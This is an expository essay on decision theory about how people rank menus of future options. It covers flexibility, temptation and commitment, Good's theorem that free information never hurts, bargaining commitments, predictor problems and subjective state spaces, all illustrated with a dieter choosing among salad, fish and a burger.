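# Preferences over menus, temptation and the value of commitment

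## Ranking sets of future options

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, among options. One branch studies an earlier choice, in which the agent selects the set of options from which she will later pick one. Economists call such a set a menu. A diner chooses a menu when she picks a restaurant. A saver chooses one when she opens an account in spring that blocks withdrawals until December, because the account limits what she can spend in autumn.

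Some people want more options on a menu than they will ever use, because they do not yet know what they will want later. Others want options removed, and some will pay for that. This second preference is harder to explain, because people can apparently just ignore options they do not want.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described a person who makes a plan, foresees that she will abandon it, and therefore removes some of her own future options. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, later gave menus a formal treatment. He studied preferences over "opportunity sets" from which an individual will then choose one item, and was interested in people who like to keep their options open. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, used the same two-stage framework to study people who want to limit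 their options, and much of the later work extends or loosens their model.

### Two dates and a lunch

The agent chooses a menu at the first of two dates. At the second, she chooses one option from that menu and consumes it. She consumes nothing earlier, so a menu matters to her only through what happens at the second date. That may include having to look at the options she turned down, as well as consuming the one she chose.

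Lunch is the example throughout. In the morning, when she is not yet hungry, a dieter books a table at a restaurant, and at lunchtime she orders there. The three dishes that matter are salad, fish and a burger. In the morning she thinks the salad would be best for her, the fish next best and the burger worst. At lunchtime the burger tempts her most and the salad least. The three dishes come from Dean's (2022) lecture slides, *Preference for Commitment*. The contrast between morning and lunchtime comes from Gul and Pesendorfer, whose example has only a vegetarian dish and a hamburger.

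Curly brackets mark a menu, so {salad, fish} is a restaurant that serves only salad and fish. A menu with one option, such as {salad}, is a singleton menu. Choosing a singleton menu leaves nothing to decide later, so the theory treats it as a commitment to its one option. An agent's ranking of singleton menus is her commitment ranking. For the dieter, it puts {salad} above {fish} and {fish} above {burger}, which is how she would rank the dishes if she could commit to one in the morning.

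The theory separates ranking menus from choosing an option from a menu. *Temptation*, a survey of the field by Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), uses two preferences: one over menus, for the first date, and one over options, for the second. An ordinary agent's ranking of options determines her ranking of menus. She will order the dish she ranks highest among those available, so she values a restaurant by its best dish. If she likes fish most, she prefers {fish, burger} to {burger, salad}, but if she likes burgers most, she is indifferent between the two.

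The separation starts to matter once the models include temptation. Dean (2017), in *Preference for Commitment*, an earlier version of the slides, stresses that temptation affects the agent only when she chooses *from* a menu, not when she chooses *between* menus. This is an idealisation, since somebody who is hungry when picking a restaurant at one o'clock is probably not ranking menus coolly. But the models require a date at which the agent can judge her later situation without being in it, and here that date is the morning.

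### Five places for one menu

If an agent strictly prefers {salad} to {burger}, the restaurant that serves both can rank in only five places relative to the two singleton menus. The place she gives it is the informative part of her ranking. In the table, ≻ means "strictly preferred to" and ~ means "exactly as good as".

| Menu ranking | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| {salad, burger} ≻ {salad} ≻ {burger} | She wants flexibility |
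| {salad} ~ {salad, burger} ≻ {burger} | No temptation |
| {salad} ≻ {salad, burger} ≻ {burger} | She expects to resist the burger, at a cost |
| {salad} ≻ {salad, burger} ~ {burger} | She expects to yield to the burger |
| {salad} ≻ {burger} ≻ {salad, burger} | Guilt, or something like it |

An agent without temptation is the ordinary agent, who judges a menu by its best item. She expects to order the salad, so a burger on the menu makes no difference to her.

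If the agent expects to yield and eat the burger, the salad adds nothing for her, so she ranks {salad, burger} no higher than {burger}. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) calls the burger in this case an overwhelming temptation. It is a resistible temptation when she ranks {salad, burger} strictly between {salad} and {burger}. She then expects to eat the salad, so she prefers {salad, burger} to {burger}, but she prefers {salad} to both because resisting the burger takes effort. In both cases she strictly prefers part of the menu to the whole, which economists call a preference for commitment. She wants the burger removed because she would eat it if she expects to yield, and because of the effort of resisting it if she does not.

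The middle ranking can also arise without any struggle for self-control. Suppose the dieter does not know whether she will crave the burger. She gives in on days when the craving comes and eats the salad on the others. She ranks {salad, burger} between the two singleton menus because it gives her a gamble between a good lunch and a bad one. To tell the two explanations apart, Toussaert asks people what they expect to choose as well as how they rank the menus, since only the diner with unpredictable cravings expects to give in some of the time.

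The value of flexibility is easiest to see when people choose a menu long before they choose from it. In Dean's example, people decide now whether a drinks menu for a day six months away will offer only cocoa, only lemonade, or both. They don't yet know whether the day will be sunny or windy, so most would want both. Similarly, a diner who usually prefers salad may want a burger on the menu in case she arrives cold and ravenous, in which case she would order it without regret.

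In the last row, the agent would rather be stuck with the burger than be free to choose. Toussaert, following work by Igor Kopylov, explains this by guilt, since eating a burger is worse when one could have had the salad. Gul and Pesendorfer mention that the pattern could also arise if temptation accumulates, so that larger menus tempt more. The central axiom of their own model, set betweenness, rules out the top and bottom rows of the table and permits the three in the middle.

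### What lunch alone cannot show

All this may seem a roundabout way to study eating habits. One could simply watch what people order.

Lipman and Pesendorfer point out that in the standard model an agent's ranking of options already fixes her ranking of menus, so her choice of menu at the first date adds no information. It does add information about someone who struggles with her diet. Imagine two customers who order the burger whenever it is available. One loves burgers and books burger restaurants. The other books the salad bar whenever she can, and eats a burger only when a colleague chooses the place. An observer who saw only their lunch orders would conclude that both are getting what they want, but could tell them apart by also seeing which restaurants they book in the morning.

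Two people who always order salad can differ in the same way: one has no interest in burgers, while the other badly wants one and resists every day. Toussaert's example from public policy is a ban on smoking in public places. Former smokers who never relapse may still gain from the ban because it spares them the effort of abstaining, but a study that counted failed attempts to quit would show no benefit for them.

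When a woman books the salad bar instead of a restaurant with a larger menu, we don't see what she would have ordered at the restaurant, so we can't tell from her booking whether she wanted to avoid giving in to temptation or the effort of resisting it. Finding out requires observing someone who prefers the smaller menu but gets the larger one. Toussaert notes that this rarely happens in naturally occurring data, so researchers have to arrange it.

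### Three kinds of planner

When the agent chooses a menu at the first date, she forecasts what she will choose from it at the second. Philosophers often illustrate this with Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes his options in a way that translates directly into menus. If he has the crew tie him to the mast, his menu is a singleton, getting home with some humiliation. If he sails unrestrained, his menu has two items, staying with the sirens for good or getting home with his dignity intact. He would like the dignified homecoming best, but he knows that he will stay once he hears the singing.

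A naive planner picks the plan that looks best now and assumes she will carry it out. A sophisticated planner works out what she will actually choose later and picks her first step accordingly. A resolute planner later sticks to the plan she originally judged best.

A naive Ulysses therefore sails unrestrained and never gets home, while a sophisticated one asks to be tied to the mast. Strotz had already drawn this contrast for consumers. A consumer who does not notice that she keeps abandoning her plans becomes, in his word, a "spendthrift", while one who does notice can either close off options in advance or settle for the best plan she will actually follow.

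Resolute choice is the most contested of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what it could mean to choose against one's own preferences for the sake of an earlier plan, given that preferences are supposed to guide choice. If the agent cares about keeping to her plans, that concern arguably belongs among her preferences already. The dieter who resists the burger through effort is not necessarily resolute in this sense. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she orders the salad because she still prefers it at lunchtime, after accounting for both the craving and the effort of resisting it.

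Most models of menu choice assume a sophisticated agent. Lipman and Pesendorfer state the assumption as an axiom: if adding an option to a menu makes the menu strictly better, then at the second date the agent strictly prefers that option to everything else on the menu. Without such an assumption, the table above would be hard to interpret. A naive dieter who is sure she will order the salad is indifferent between {salad, burger} and {salad}, like a person with no temptation, and then eats the burger. Or she might rank {salad, burger} strictly above {burger} and still eat the burger. She would then be valuing the availability of a salad she was never going to order, which Lipman and Pesendorfer interpret as self-deception.

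Real people may not forecast their own choices this well. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, an experimental study of people whose choices over time were inconsistent, found that most subjects were naive or resolute and very few were sophisticated. This is a reason to treat sophistication as a working assumption and check it wherever the data allow.

### Lotteries and mixtures of menus

The options so far have been dishes, but since about 2001 most of the theory has used lotteries over dishes. A lottery assigns a probability to each option, and the probabilities add up to one. For example, ½ salad + ½ burger is an order that brings either dish with equal chance. A dish that is certain to arrive also counts as a lottery. A menu is then a set of lotteries. Gul and Pesendorfer credit the idea to an early version of *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, by Dekel,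 Lipman and Rustichini. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini admit that menus of lotteries are artificial when the options are food. They add that a diner presumably cares more about spices, temperature and texture than about the name of the dish, and that a name on a card is already something of a gamble over those qualities.

Lotteries make it possible to mix two menus. To mix menu A and menu B with weight α on A, pair every item of A with every item of B and blend each pair:

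αA + (1 − α)B = {αp + (1 − α)q : p in A, q in B}

With equal weights, mixing {salad, burger} with {fish} gives a menu of two lotteries, ½ salad + ½ fish and ½ burger + ½ fish. Mixing {salad, burger} with {salad, fish} gives a menu of four items: salad for certain (from mixing salad with itself), ½ salad + ½ fish, ½ burger + ½ salad, and ½ burger + ½ fish.

The mixed menu is similar to a coin toss between restaurants in which heads sends the dieter to {salad, burger} and tails sends her to {fish}. If she will order salad after heads, her lunch as seen from the morning is ½ salad + ½ fish. If she will order the burger after heads, it is ½ burger + ½ fish. These are the two items in the mixed menu. The only difference is that the coin lands before she orders in the toss between restaurants and after she orders from the mixed menu. An agent who does not care about this timing, and whose lunchtime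 preferences over lotteries follow the usual rules of expected utility, should regard the two situations as equally good.

Because of that equivalence, independence, the main axiom of expected utility, can be applied to menus. It requires that if A is strictly better than B, then mixing each of them in the same proportion with a third menu C leaves the A mixture strictly better. The usual justification still applies, since C is equally likely to come up in both mixtures and so should not affect how A compares with B. Together with a complete and transitive ranking and a continuity condition, independence yields a utility for menus that is linear, meaning that the utility of a half-and-half mixture of two menus is the average of their utilities.

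Linearity makes it possible to measure how much menus differ in value, as well as to rank them. Suppose the dieter ranks {salad, fish} strictly between {salad} and {fish}. Plain dishes allow no finer comparison, but with lotteries one can look for a commitment that she finds exactly as good as {salad, fish}. Suppose this is an even chance of salad or fish, the singleton menu {½ salad + ½ fish}. By linearity, its value lies halfway between the values of {salad} and {fish}. Adding fish to the menu {salad} therefore lowers its value half as much as replacing salad with fish would.

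The method excludes some plausible agents. It does not fit a diner who hates suspense and wants the coin to land before she orders, or one who is not tempted at all by a small chance of a burger but is strongly tempted by a guaranteed one.

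## Why a consistent expected-utility agent never pays to lose an option

The ordinary agent judges a restaurant by its best dish, so adding a worse restaurant's dishes to a better one's menu changes nothing for her. Kreps turned this into an axiom, which Lipman and Pesendorfer restate for menus of lotteries. Write ≽ for "at least as good as", and A ∪ B for the menu that offers everything on A and everything on B. The standard axiom is:

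if A ≽ B, then A ∪ B ~ A

Now suppose that B is a subset of A, and that the agent finds B at least as good as A. By the axiom, B ∪ A ~ B. Since A includes everything in B, B ∪ A is A, and therefore A ~ B. She may be indifferent to losing the extra options, but she cannot strictly prefer to lose them. If she cares about money, she will not pay to remove them, because removing them would not make her better off.

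Utilities give the same result. Lipman and Pesendorfer add the standard axiom to the assumptions about menus of lotteries described earlier. They show that, unless the agent is indifferent between all menus, the axioms hold exactly when some utility u over options gives the value of every menu:

W(A) = the highest u(a) among the options a in A

The same u determines what she picks at the second date. Dean gives the salad a utility of 4, the fish 2 and the burger 1. A restaurant with all three is worth 4. Removing the burger leaves that value at 4, while removing the salad lowers it to 2. The dieter would therefore pay up to 2 units to keep the salad but nothing to get rid of the burger, because removing an option can never raise the highest utility on the menu.

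### News before lunch

So far the agent learns nothing between the two dates. Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the salad will have wilted by lunchtime, making it worth 0, and that the waiter will warn her before she orders. In the morning, {salad} is worth 3 and {fish} is worth 2. The menu {salad, fish} is worth 3.5, because she will order the fish only if the salad has wilted. Adding the burger leaves the value at 3.5.

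More generally, let μ(s) be the probability that she learns s, and u(a, s) the utility of option a in that case. Then

W(A) = Σ μ(s) × [the highest u(a, s) among the options a in A]

Whatever she learns, the best item on a larger menu is at least as good as the best item on any part of it. The same must be true on average, so she still has no reason to pay for a smaller menu. The standard axiom no longer holds, since {salad, fish} is now strictly better than either dish alone. But her preferences still satisfy monotonicity, the weaker condition that a menu is at least as good as every subset of it, and this is enough to rule out paying to lose an option.

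Decision theorists know the same inequality as the theorem that free information never hurts. Its usual source is a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered by comparing two ways of choosing, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof. Let f(j, k) be what act j contributes to expected utility through the cases where an observation has result k. Choosing without the observation yields the largest total that any single act can achieve. Choosing after it yields the largest contribution for each result, added up:

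Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the observation shows. The dieter expects 3 if she has to order before the waiter speaks and 3.5 if she can wait, so the warning is worth half a unit to her. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a version of the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

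Good's theorem can be read as a result about menus. A diner who waits for the waiter's news can choose a plan that depends on it, such as "salad if it is fresh, fish if it has wilted", or one that doesn't, such as "salad whatever the waiter tells me". A diner who orders at once can choose only plans that don't depend on the news, so turning down free information amounts to choosing a smaller menu.

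### What the argument takes for granted

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms looked for unstated assumptions in Good's proof. One is that observing something does not change it. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure a match is dry by lighting it. Another assumption is that the agent knows she will learn properly from what she sees and then choose the best act.

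The argument about menus has similar premises. The agent ranks options the same way at both dates, and only the option she chooses affects her. Deliberation takes her no time or effort, she forecasts her own choices correctly, and nobody else reacts to her menu. If any of these premises fails, she may pay to lose an option.

In Strotz's case, the dieter knows in the morning that she will put the burger first at lunchtime. Since she will get the burger, {salad, burger} is worth only 1 by her morning ranking, and she would pay up to 3 units to have the burger removed. A dieter who keeps the same ranking can still respond to news. If the salad wilts, she will rank the fish higher, and in the morning she already agrees that she should. Ulysses does not agree in advance with the change he foresees. In Skyrms's version of the story, the sirens change his beliefs rather than his tastes, so that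 he stops thinking the rocks are dangerous. He doesn't regard the song as evidence about the rocks and expects them to be as dangerous as ever, so he has good reason to block out the song.

An agent can also stick to her plans perfectly and still want a smaller menu. Dean compares {salad} with {salad, fish} for a dieter who finds the fish slightly tempting. She plans to order the salad and does so from either menu. But in Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control model, {salad} gives her a utility of 4 and {salad, fish} only 3, because turning down the fish lowers her utility by 1. Dynamic consistency, which means choosing later what one planned to choose, is therefore not enough for the result. The options she leaves on the menu must also not affect her utility. Someone who regrets forgone options fails this condition too.

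Counting "salad with fish refused" and "salad with nothing refused" as different outcomes keeps the theorem true, but it then no longer applies to restaurant menus such as {salad} and {salad, fish}. Under this description the two menus have no outcome in common, so the first is not part of the second.

Deliberation usually takes time and effort, and a tenth dish may not be worth the trouble of reading about it. Even free information can do harm if it never runs out. Skyrms imagines someone who can always get more of it and always postpone acting, so if she never refuses it, she never acts.

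How much people will pay to lose an option depends on what they expect to choose, and that expectation can be wrong. A dieter who would order the salad, but is afraid that she won't, will pay to have the burger removed and get nothing for her money. A naive dieter pays nothing because she expects to order the salad, and then orders the burger.

### Rivals who can see the menu

So far, the agents have chosen from their menus without anyone else involved. In Schelling (1956), *An Essay on Bargaining*, the value of losing options comes entirely from how other people respond. Schelling's buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so he cannot convince her that $16,000 is his limit just by saying so. He therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At a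 price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. The seller will then accept $16,000 if she prefers that to not selling at all.

The buyer has made his own menu worse. If the seller had already fixed her price at $18,000, a buyer without the bet would gain $2,000 and the buyer with the bet would gain nothing. With the seller's behaviour held fixed, he is always at least as well off without the bet. The bet helps him only because the seller sees it and changes what she does. The proof about menus does not apply here because it compares A with B while everything else stays the same.

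This is why Schelling insists that the seller must see and understand the commitment. A secret bet only gives up flexibility. Even a visible one may fail if the seller can find the third party and pay them a little to cancel it. Betting with many people makes that harder, and so does sending an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. Schelling suggests that union leaders do something similar when they stir up their members before wage talks, so that the leaders could not accept a low offer even if they wanted to.

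If both sides can make binding declarations, whoever makes the first one wins. If the declarations travel by post, the buyer may sign a letter binding himself to $16,000 when the seller's letter, binding her to $19,000, is already on its way. The sale then fails, though both would have preferred almost any price between the two. Someone who cannot receive messages may even have an advantage, if the other side knows this, because nothing the other side sends can deter him from committing himself.

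Schelling's buyer faces no temptation and expects no change in his tastes. He would rank the possible prices in the same order before and during the negotiation. So when someone pays to lose an option, an observer can't infer temptation without first ruling out that the person did it to influence someone else.

### Predictors

A rival does not need to see a contract if she can predict what the agent will do. In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift if she will pay once they reach the city. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the payment at $1,000 and treats being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy.

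Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause. Once the agent is in the city, paying would only lose her $1,000, so if she follows this theory, she keeps the money. She can work this out while still in the desert, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

By the same theory, though, an agent in the desert should bind herself to pay if she can. Suppose the driver judges both honest and dishonest promises correctly 99 times in 100. An agent who has bound herself to pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent who will refuse to pay gets the lift only when the driver misjudges her, so her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent who would otherwise refuse should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,010 to lose the option of not paying the $1,000.

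The timing of a commitment matters in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because nothing the agent does after the prediction can change the contents. But committing before the prediction to take only the opaque box would make the predictor more likely to fill it, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit then should. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers a version where the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. The agent cannot commit early enough to influence it, so a causal decision theorist will not pay to commit. She takes both boxes and usually ends up with $1,000.

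Evidential decision theory, the main rival, ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. Its followers take only the opaque box, because taking both would be a sign that the opaque one is empty. They also break the rule that free information never hurts. Skyrms supposes that the experimenter offers a look inside the opaque box before the choice, and that the experimenter's predictions are just as accurate for people who look. An evidential agent knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. Looking would therefore be a sign that the opaque box is empty, so she declines. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory.

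But causal decision theorists may pay to avoid a choice. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two boxes for sale, of which a buyer may take one or neither. In the version that Schwarz discusses in *More troublesome sequential choices*, each box costs $1, and a reliable predictor has put $3 in every box that it expected the buyer not to buy. The predictor cannot have expected her to buy both, so at least one box contains $3. A causal decision theorist picks the box she thinks is more likely to be full. She gives it at least an even chance of holding $3, so she thinks it is worth buying for $1. But if the predictor is right three times in four, the box she picks contains 75 cents on average, and she loses an average of 25 cents. If she anticipates this, she would do better to pay 20 cents beforehand not to be offered the boxes.

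Her tastes are the same throughout, and her payment need not influence the prediction. She judges the purchase a loss in advance and a gain when the time comes. She therefore violates the premise that an agent ranks options the same way at both dates, even though she has no craving.

### Keeping the option and not using it

A resolute planner may wonder why anyone should pay for a commitment device. If paying the driver was part of her best plan in the desert, she can pay when she reaches the city, even though she is free to walk off. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a theory on which agents do this. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had, and that binding takes foresight and often money. Their agent keeps the option to walk off but pays the driver anyway, so she doesn't need a device to force her to pay.

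This works against the driver because she can tell what the agent is going to do. It wouldn't help Schelling's buyer much. If the seller can read a contract but can't judge the buyer's character, even a strong-willed buyer needs the bet.

Philosophers also disagree about whether keeping such a plan is rational. David Gauthier argued that it is rational to act on a disposition if having that disposition is good for the agent. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies with a story about two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide his intentions. One makes threats with a bomb and always carries them out. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then the first man, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Becoming a threat-ignorer was sensible, but if the second man ignores this threat,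 both will die. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring it would be rational, but later held that an agent need not keep a disposition after learning that it has made his life worse.

Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. If he is right, the hitchhiker has excellent reason to become a person who pays, but this does not show that she has any reason to pay once she is in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory of rational choice should not recommend abandoning itself in this way. The coconut story only makes the hitchhiker's difficulty more severe. In both stories the disposition has already brought its benefit by the time the agent must act on it, though the hitchhiker loses much less by doing so.

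Others, such as Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, whose defence Meacham discusses, blame the agent's circumstances. They hold that it is no objection to a decision theory if agents who follow it do badly only because they cannot bind themselves. In one of their cases, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple within two minutes, each half the size of the one before. God will expel her from Eden if she accepts infinitely many. One more piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she takes each piece as it comes and loses Eden. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number, she would. The theorem about menus does not apply to her, because it assumes that every menu has a best item, and for every finite number of pieces one more would be better.

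Meacham rejects the defence. The defence also does not help a causal decision theorist whose predictor acted before she was born, because she does badly even if she can bind herself.

The dieter's resoluteness would be visible in her bookings, because if she can hold to her morning plan without effort, she won't pay extra for the salad bar.

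## Preference for flexibility when future tastes are uncertain

In the example where the salad may have wilted, an observer knows what the diner is unsure about and can work out what each menu is worth to her. Kreps instead assumed that the observer sees only how she ranks menus, and asked whether her ranking is consistent with being unsure of her own future tastes.

Beyond a complete and transitive ranking, Kreps needed two conditions. One is monotonicity. The other concerns additions that gain nothing:

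if A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C

Suppose a diner gains nothing from adding fish to the menu {salad, burger}. The natural explanation is that, whatever her mood at lunchtime, she will like the salad or the burger at least as much as the fish. Adding soup to the menu cannot change that, so she should gain nothing from adding fish to {salad, burger, soup} either.

Kreps proved that, with finitely many dishes, a ranking meets both conditions exactly when some set of states s and some utilities u(a, s) give the value of every menu as

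W(A) = Σ [the highest u(a, s) among the options a in A]

This is the formula for the wilted salad with the probabilities folded into the utilities, except that nobody hands the observer a list of states. Each s is a subjective state, a taste the diner might turn out to have, and the observer infers it from her ranking. Two states are enough for an example:

| | If she arrives warm | If she arrives cold |
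|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 |
| Fish | 3 | 2 |
| Burger | 1 | 3 |

Here {salad} and {burger} are worth 4 each, and {salad, burger} is worth 4 + 3 = 7. Someone who knew what she would want could never rank the pair above both single dishes. Fish is the best dish to commit to, at 5, because it is decent in both states. Adding it to {salad, burger} doesn't raise the menu's value, though, because one of the other dishes is better in each state.

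Many people value flexibility in this way. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Dean and McNeill (2014) offered subjects menus of work contracts, and 48% strictly preferred flexibility.

Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that any monotonic ranking could come from someone who is unsure of her tastes and extremely pessimistic about them, so that she values a menu at what its best dish is worth to her in the worst state. Suppose bread is worth 1 to her in both states. Then {bread} is worth 1, and so is {bread, salad}, because bread is still the best she can do if she arrives cold. {bread, burger} is also worth 1, but {bread, burger, salad} is worth 3. Adding salad therefore raises the value of {bread, burger} but not of {bread}, a pattern that monotonicity allows and Kreps's other condition rules out.

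### Two lists of states for one diner

Kreps's states have a weakness, which Dekel and colleagues illustrate with an agent who cares only about the number of items on a menu. Her ranking meets both of Kreps's conditions. Either of two lists of states will produce it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, set both out, here with dishes in place of letters:

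| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fish | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Burger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With the s states, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 1, 2 and 3. With the t states, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. Both lists give the same ranking, although they have no taste in common, because every s state has a tie between two dishes and no t state has any. Combining them into one list of six states also gives this ranking. An observer therefore can't tell from the ranking which tastes this diner thinks possible, or how many.

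A person who prefers flexibility may not be uncertain about her future tastes. She may simply like having a choice, which Nehring, in *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, calls an intrinsic preference for freedom of choice. Kreps's theorem shows only that she ranks menus as if she were unsure of her tastes, and someone who enjoys long menus for their own sake can rank them the same way.

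Lotteries can distinguish the two lists. Suppose she has the menu {salad, ½ fish + ½ burger} and can add ½ salad + ½ fish. If her tastes are the s states, the new lottery is never better than the best option already on the menu, so the menu is worth 2 with or without it. If they are the t states, the new lottery is worth 1.5 in t₂, where nothing else on the menu is worth more than 1, so adding it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5.

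Dekel and colleagues prove that such a test always exists if each possible later taste obeys expected utility. The lotteries over three dishes fill a triangle, and an expected-utility taste has straight, parallel indifference lines across it. Suppose two observers propose different finite lists of tastes, and one list includes a taste that the other lacks. A menu can be drawn as a polygon in the triangle, with one side along an indifference line of each taste on either list. Removing the disputed taste's side enlarges the polygon, and the added lotteries improve on the old menu for that taste and no other listed taste. The diner's ranking of the two menus can then show which observer is right, because the one who left the taste out must predict that she doesn't care about the additions, while the other must predict that she does for at least some menus of this kind.

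This requires only that her ranking of menus is continuous, that she is not indifferent between all menus, and that she is indifferent to an extra option of randomising among the items she already has. If her ranking is also monotonic and satisfies a weak form of independence, the expected-utility list is the shortest that reproduces it, even compared with lists that use other kinds of taste. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, use the number of states to measure how complex a ranking is, and also find bounds on that number for plain dishes.

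### Adding up the states, and when the coin lands

An observer who knows the states still does not know how the diner combines them. The pessimist who looks only at the worst state can be indifferent to randomising, and so have a unique list of states, but she does not add up utilities across states. To get a sum, Dekel and colleagues assume the full independence axiom for mixed menus.

The original proof by Dekel and colleagues had a gap. In a 2007 corrigendum with Todd Sarver, they give a ranking that satisfies all their axioms but has no representation as a sum. The ranking involves infinitely many states, and a slight change to a menu can change the menu's value disproportionately. They repair the theorem with an extra continuity axiom, which caps the change in value at a fixed multiple of the distance between the two menus. The theorem holds without this axiom for rankings with finitely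 many states and for monotonic rankings, such as that of the diner who never wants fewer options.

The argument for independence treats a mixed menu like a coin toss between menus, even though the coin lands after the agent orders. Dekel and colleagues offer it as an argument about how a rational agent should choose. It requires only that she be confident that whenever she would prefer salad to a burger, she would also prefer ½ salad + ½ fish to ½ burger + ½ fish, even if she doesn't know what would make her prefer salad.

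But she may have a good reason to want the coin to land first. Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, study people who can discover their tastes by thinking, which takes effort. Suppose {salad, burger} is worth 3 to a diner who orders without thinking and 4.5 to one who has thought it over, and the effort of thinking lowers her payoff by 1. She thinks, so the menu is worth 3.5 to her. Let {fish} also be worth 3.5. By independence, an even mixture of the two menus should be worth 3.5 too. With the mixture, however, she must decide what to order before the coin lands, and half the time she will get fish whatever she decides. Thinking now gains her only 0.75 on average, less than the 1 she loses in effort, so she orders without thinking and the mixture is worth 3.25. It is not irrational for her to prefer learning which menu she faces before working out what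 she wants from it. Ergin and Sarver call this preference aversion to contingent planning.

Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (1999) avoids the late coin altogether by having the agent rank acts that yield different menus in different states of the world, so that she knows her menu before she chooses from it. His central axiom expresses a preference for "more opportunities in expectation". But to make the subjective states unique, he has to assume that in each state every option is either good or bad, with nothing in between. That assumption suits a diner with an allergy better than one who prefers salad to fish and fish to a burger.

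### States that count against a menu

So far every state has given the diner a reason to want more. Dekel and colleagues also drop monotonicity and keep the other axioms, including the one they added in the corrigendum. With finitely many states and the weights folded into the utilities, the value of a menu becomes

W(A) = Σ₊ [the highest u(a, s) in A] − Σ₋ [the highest u(a, s) in A]

where Σ₊ runs over what they call positive states and Σ₋ over negative ones. A better best option in a positive state makes the menu more valuable, and in a negative state it makes the menu less valuable.

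The dieter who found fish slightly tempting fits this form with one positive and one negative state. In the positive state, salad gives 4 and fish gives 3. In the negative state, salad gives 0 and fish gives 1. Then {salad} is worth 4 − 0 = 4, {fish} is worth 3 − 1 = 2, and {salad, fish} is worth 4 − 1 = 3, the same values as before. Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control model always has this structure, because set betweenness allows at most one positive and one negative state.

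Regret fits as well. Go back to the diner who may arrive warm or cold, but make her order in the morning, before she knows which. Suppose that afterwards she loses K units of utility for every unit by which her order fell short of the best dish she could have had. Her menu is then worth

(1 + K) × [the highest total over both states for any single dish] − K × [the best dish in each state, added up]

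The bracket with the plus sign is a single positive state, in which she judges dishes by their totals. The other bracket contributes one negative state for each way the day might go. With K = ½, {fish} is worth 5, and the menu with all three dishes is worth 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 7 = 4. She orders fish either way, but with the longer menu she will later wish she had ordered something else.

When menus contain plain dishes, an observer cannot be sure which states are negative. Dekel and colleagues construct a ranking with two representations in which the same state counts in favor of the menu in one and against it in the other. When menus contain lotteries instead, the ranking determines both the states and their signs, so an observer can compare people. If Beth wants every addition to a menu that Ann wants, Beth's positive states include all of Ann's. If Beth objects to every addition that Ann objects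 to, Beth's negative states include all of Ann's.

It is odd to call a negative state a future taste, though. The dieter's negative state ranks fish above salad, but she never orders fish when salad is available, so that ranking never determines what she orders at lunch. *What Is an 'Endogenous State Space'?* objects to the usual reading on similar grounds, since her later rankings need not match any of the utilities in the sum. It proposes a definition of subjective states that does not treat them as rankings she will later have.

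### A rare strong craving or a common weak one

Even when every state is positive and the list is unique, the table for the diner who may arrive warm or cold contains no probabilities. She might think the two equally likely and get 6 from a burger on a cold day, or she might think the chance of arriving cold is one in five and get 15 from the burger. Either way the burger contributes 3. If the rest of the table is rescaled in the same way, every menu keeps its value, so we cannot tell from her ranking whether she expects a common weak craving or a rare strong one.

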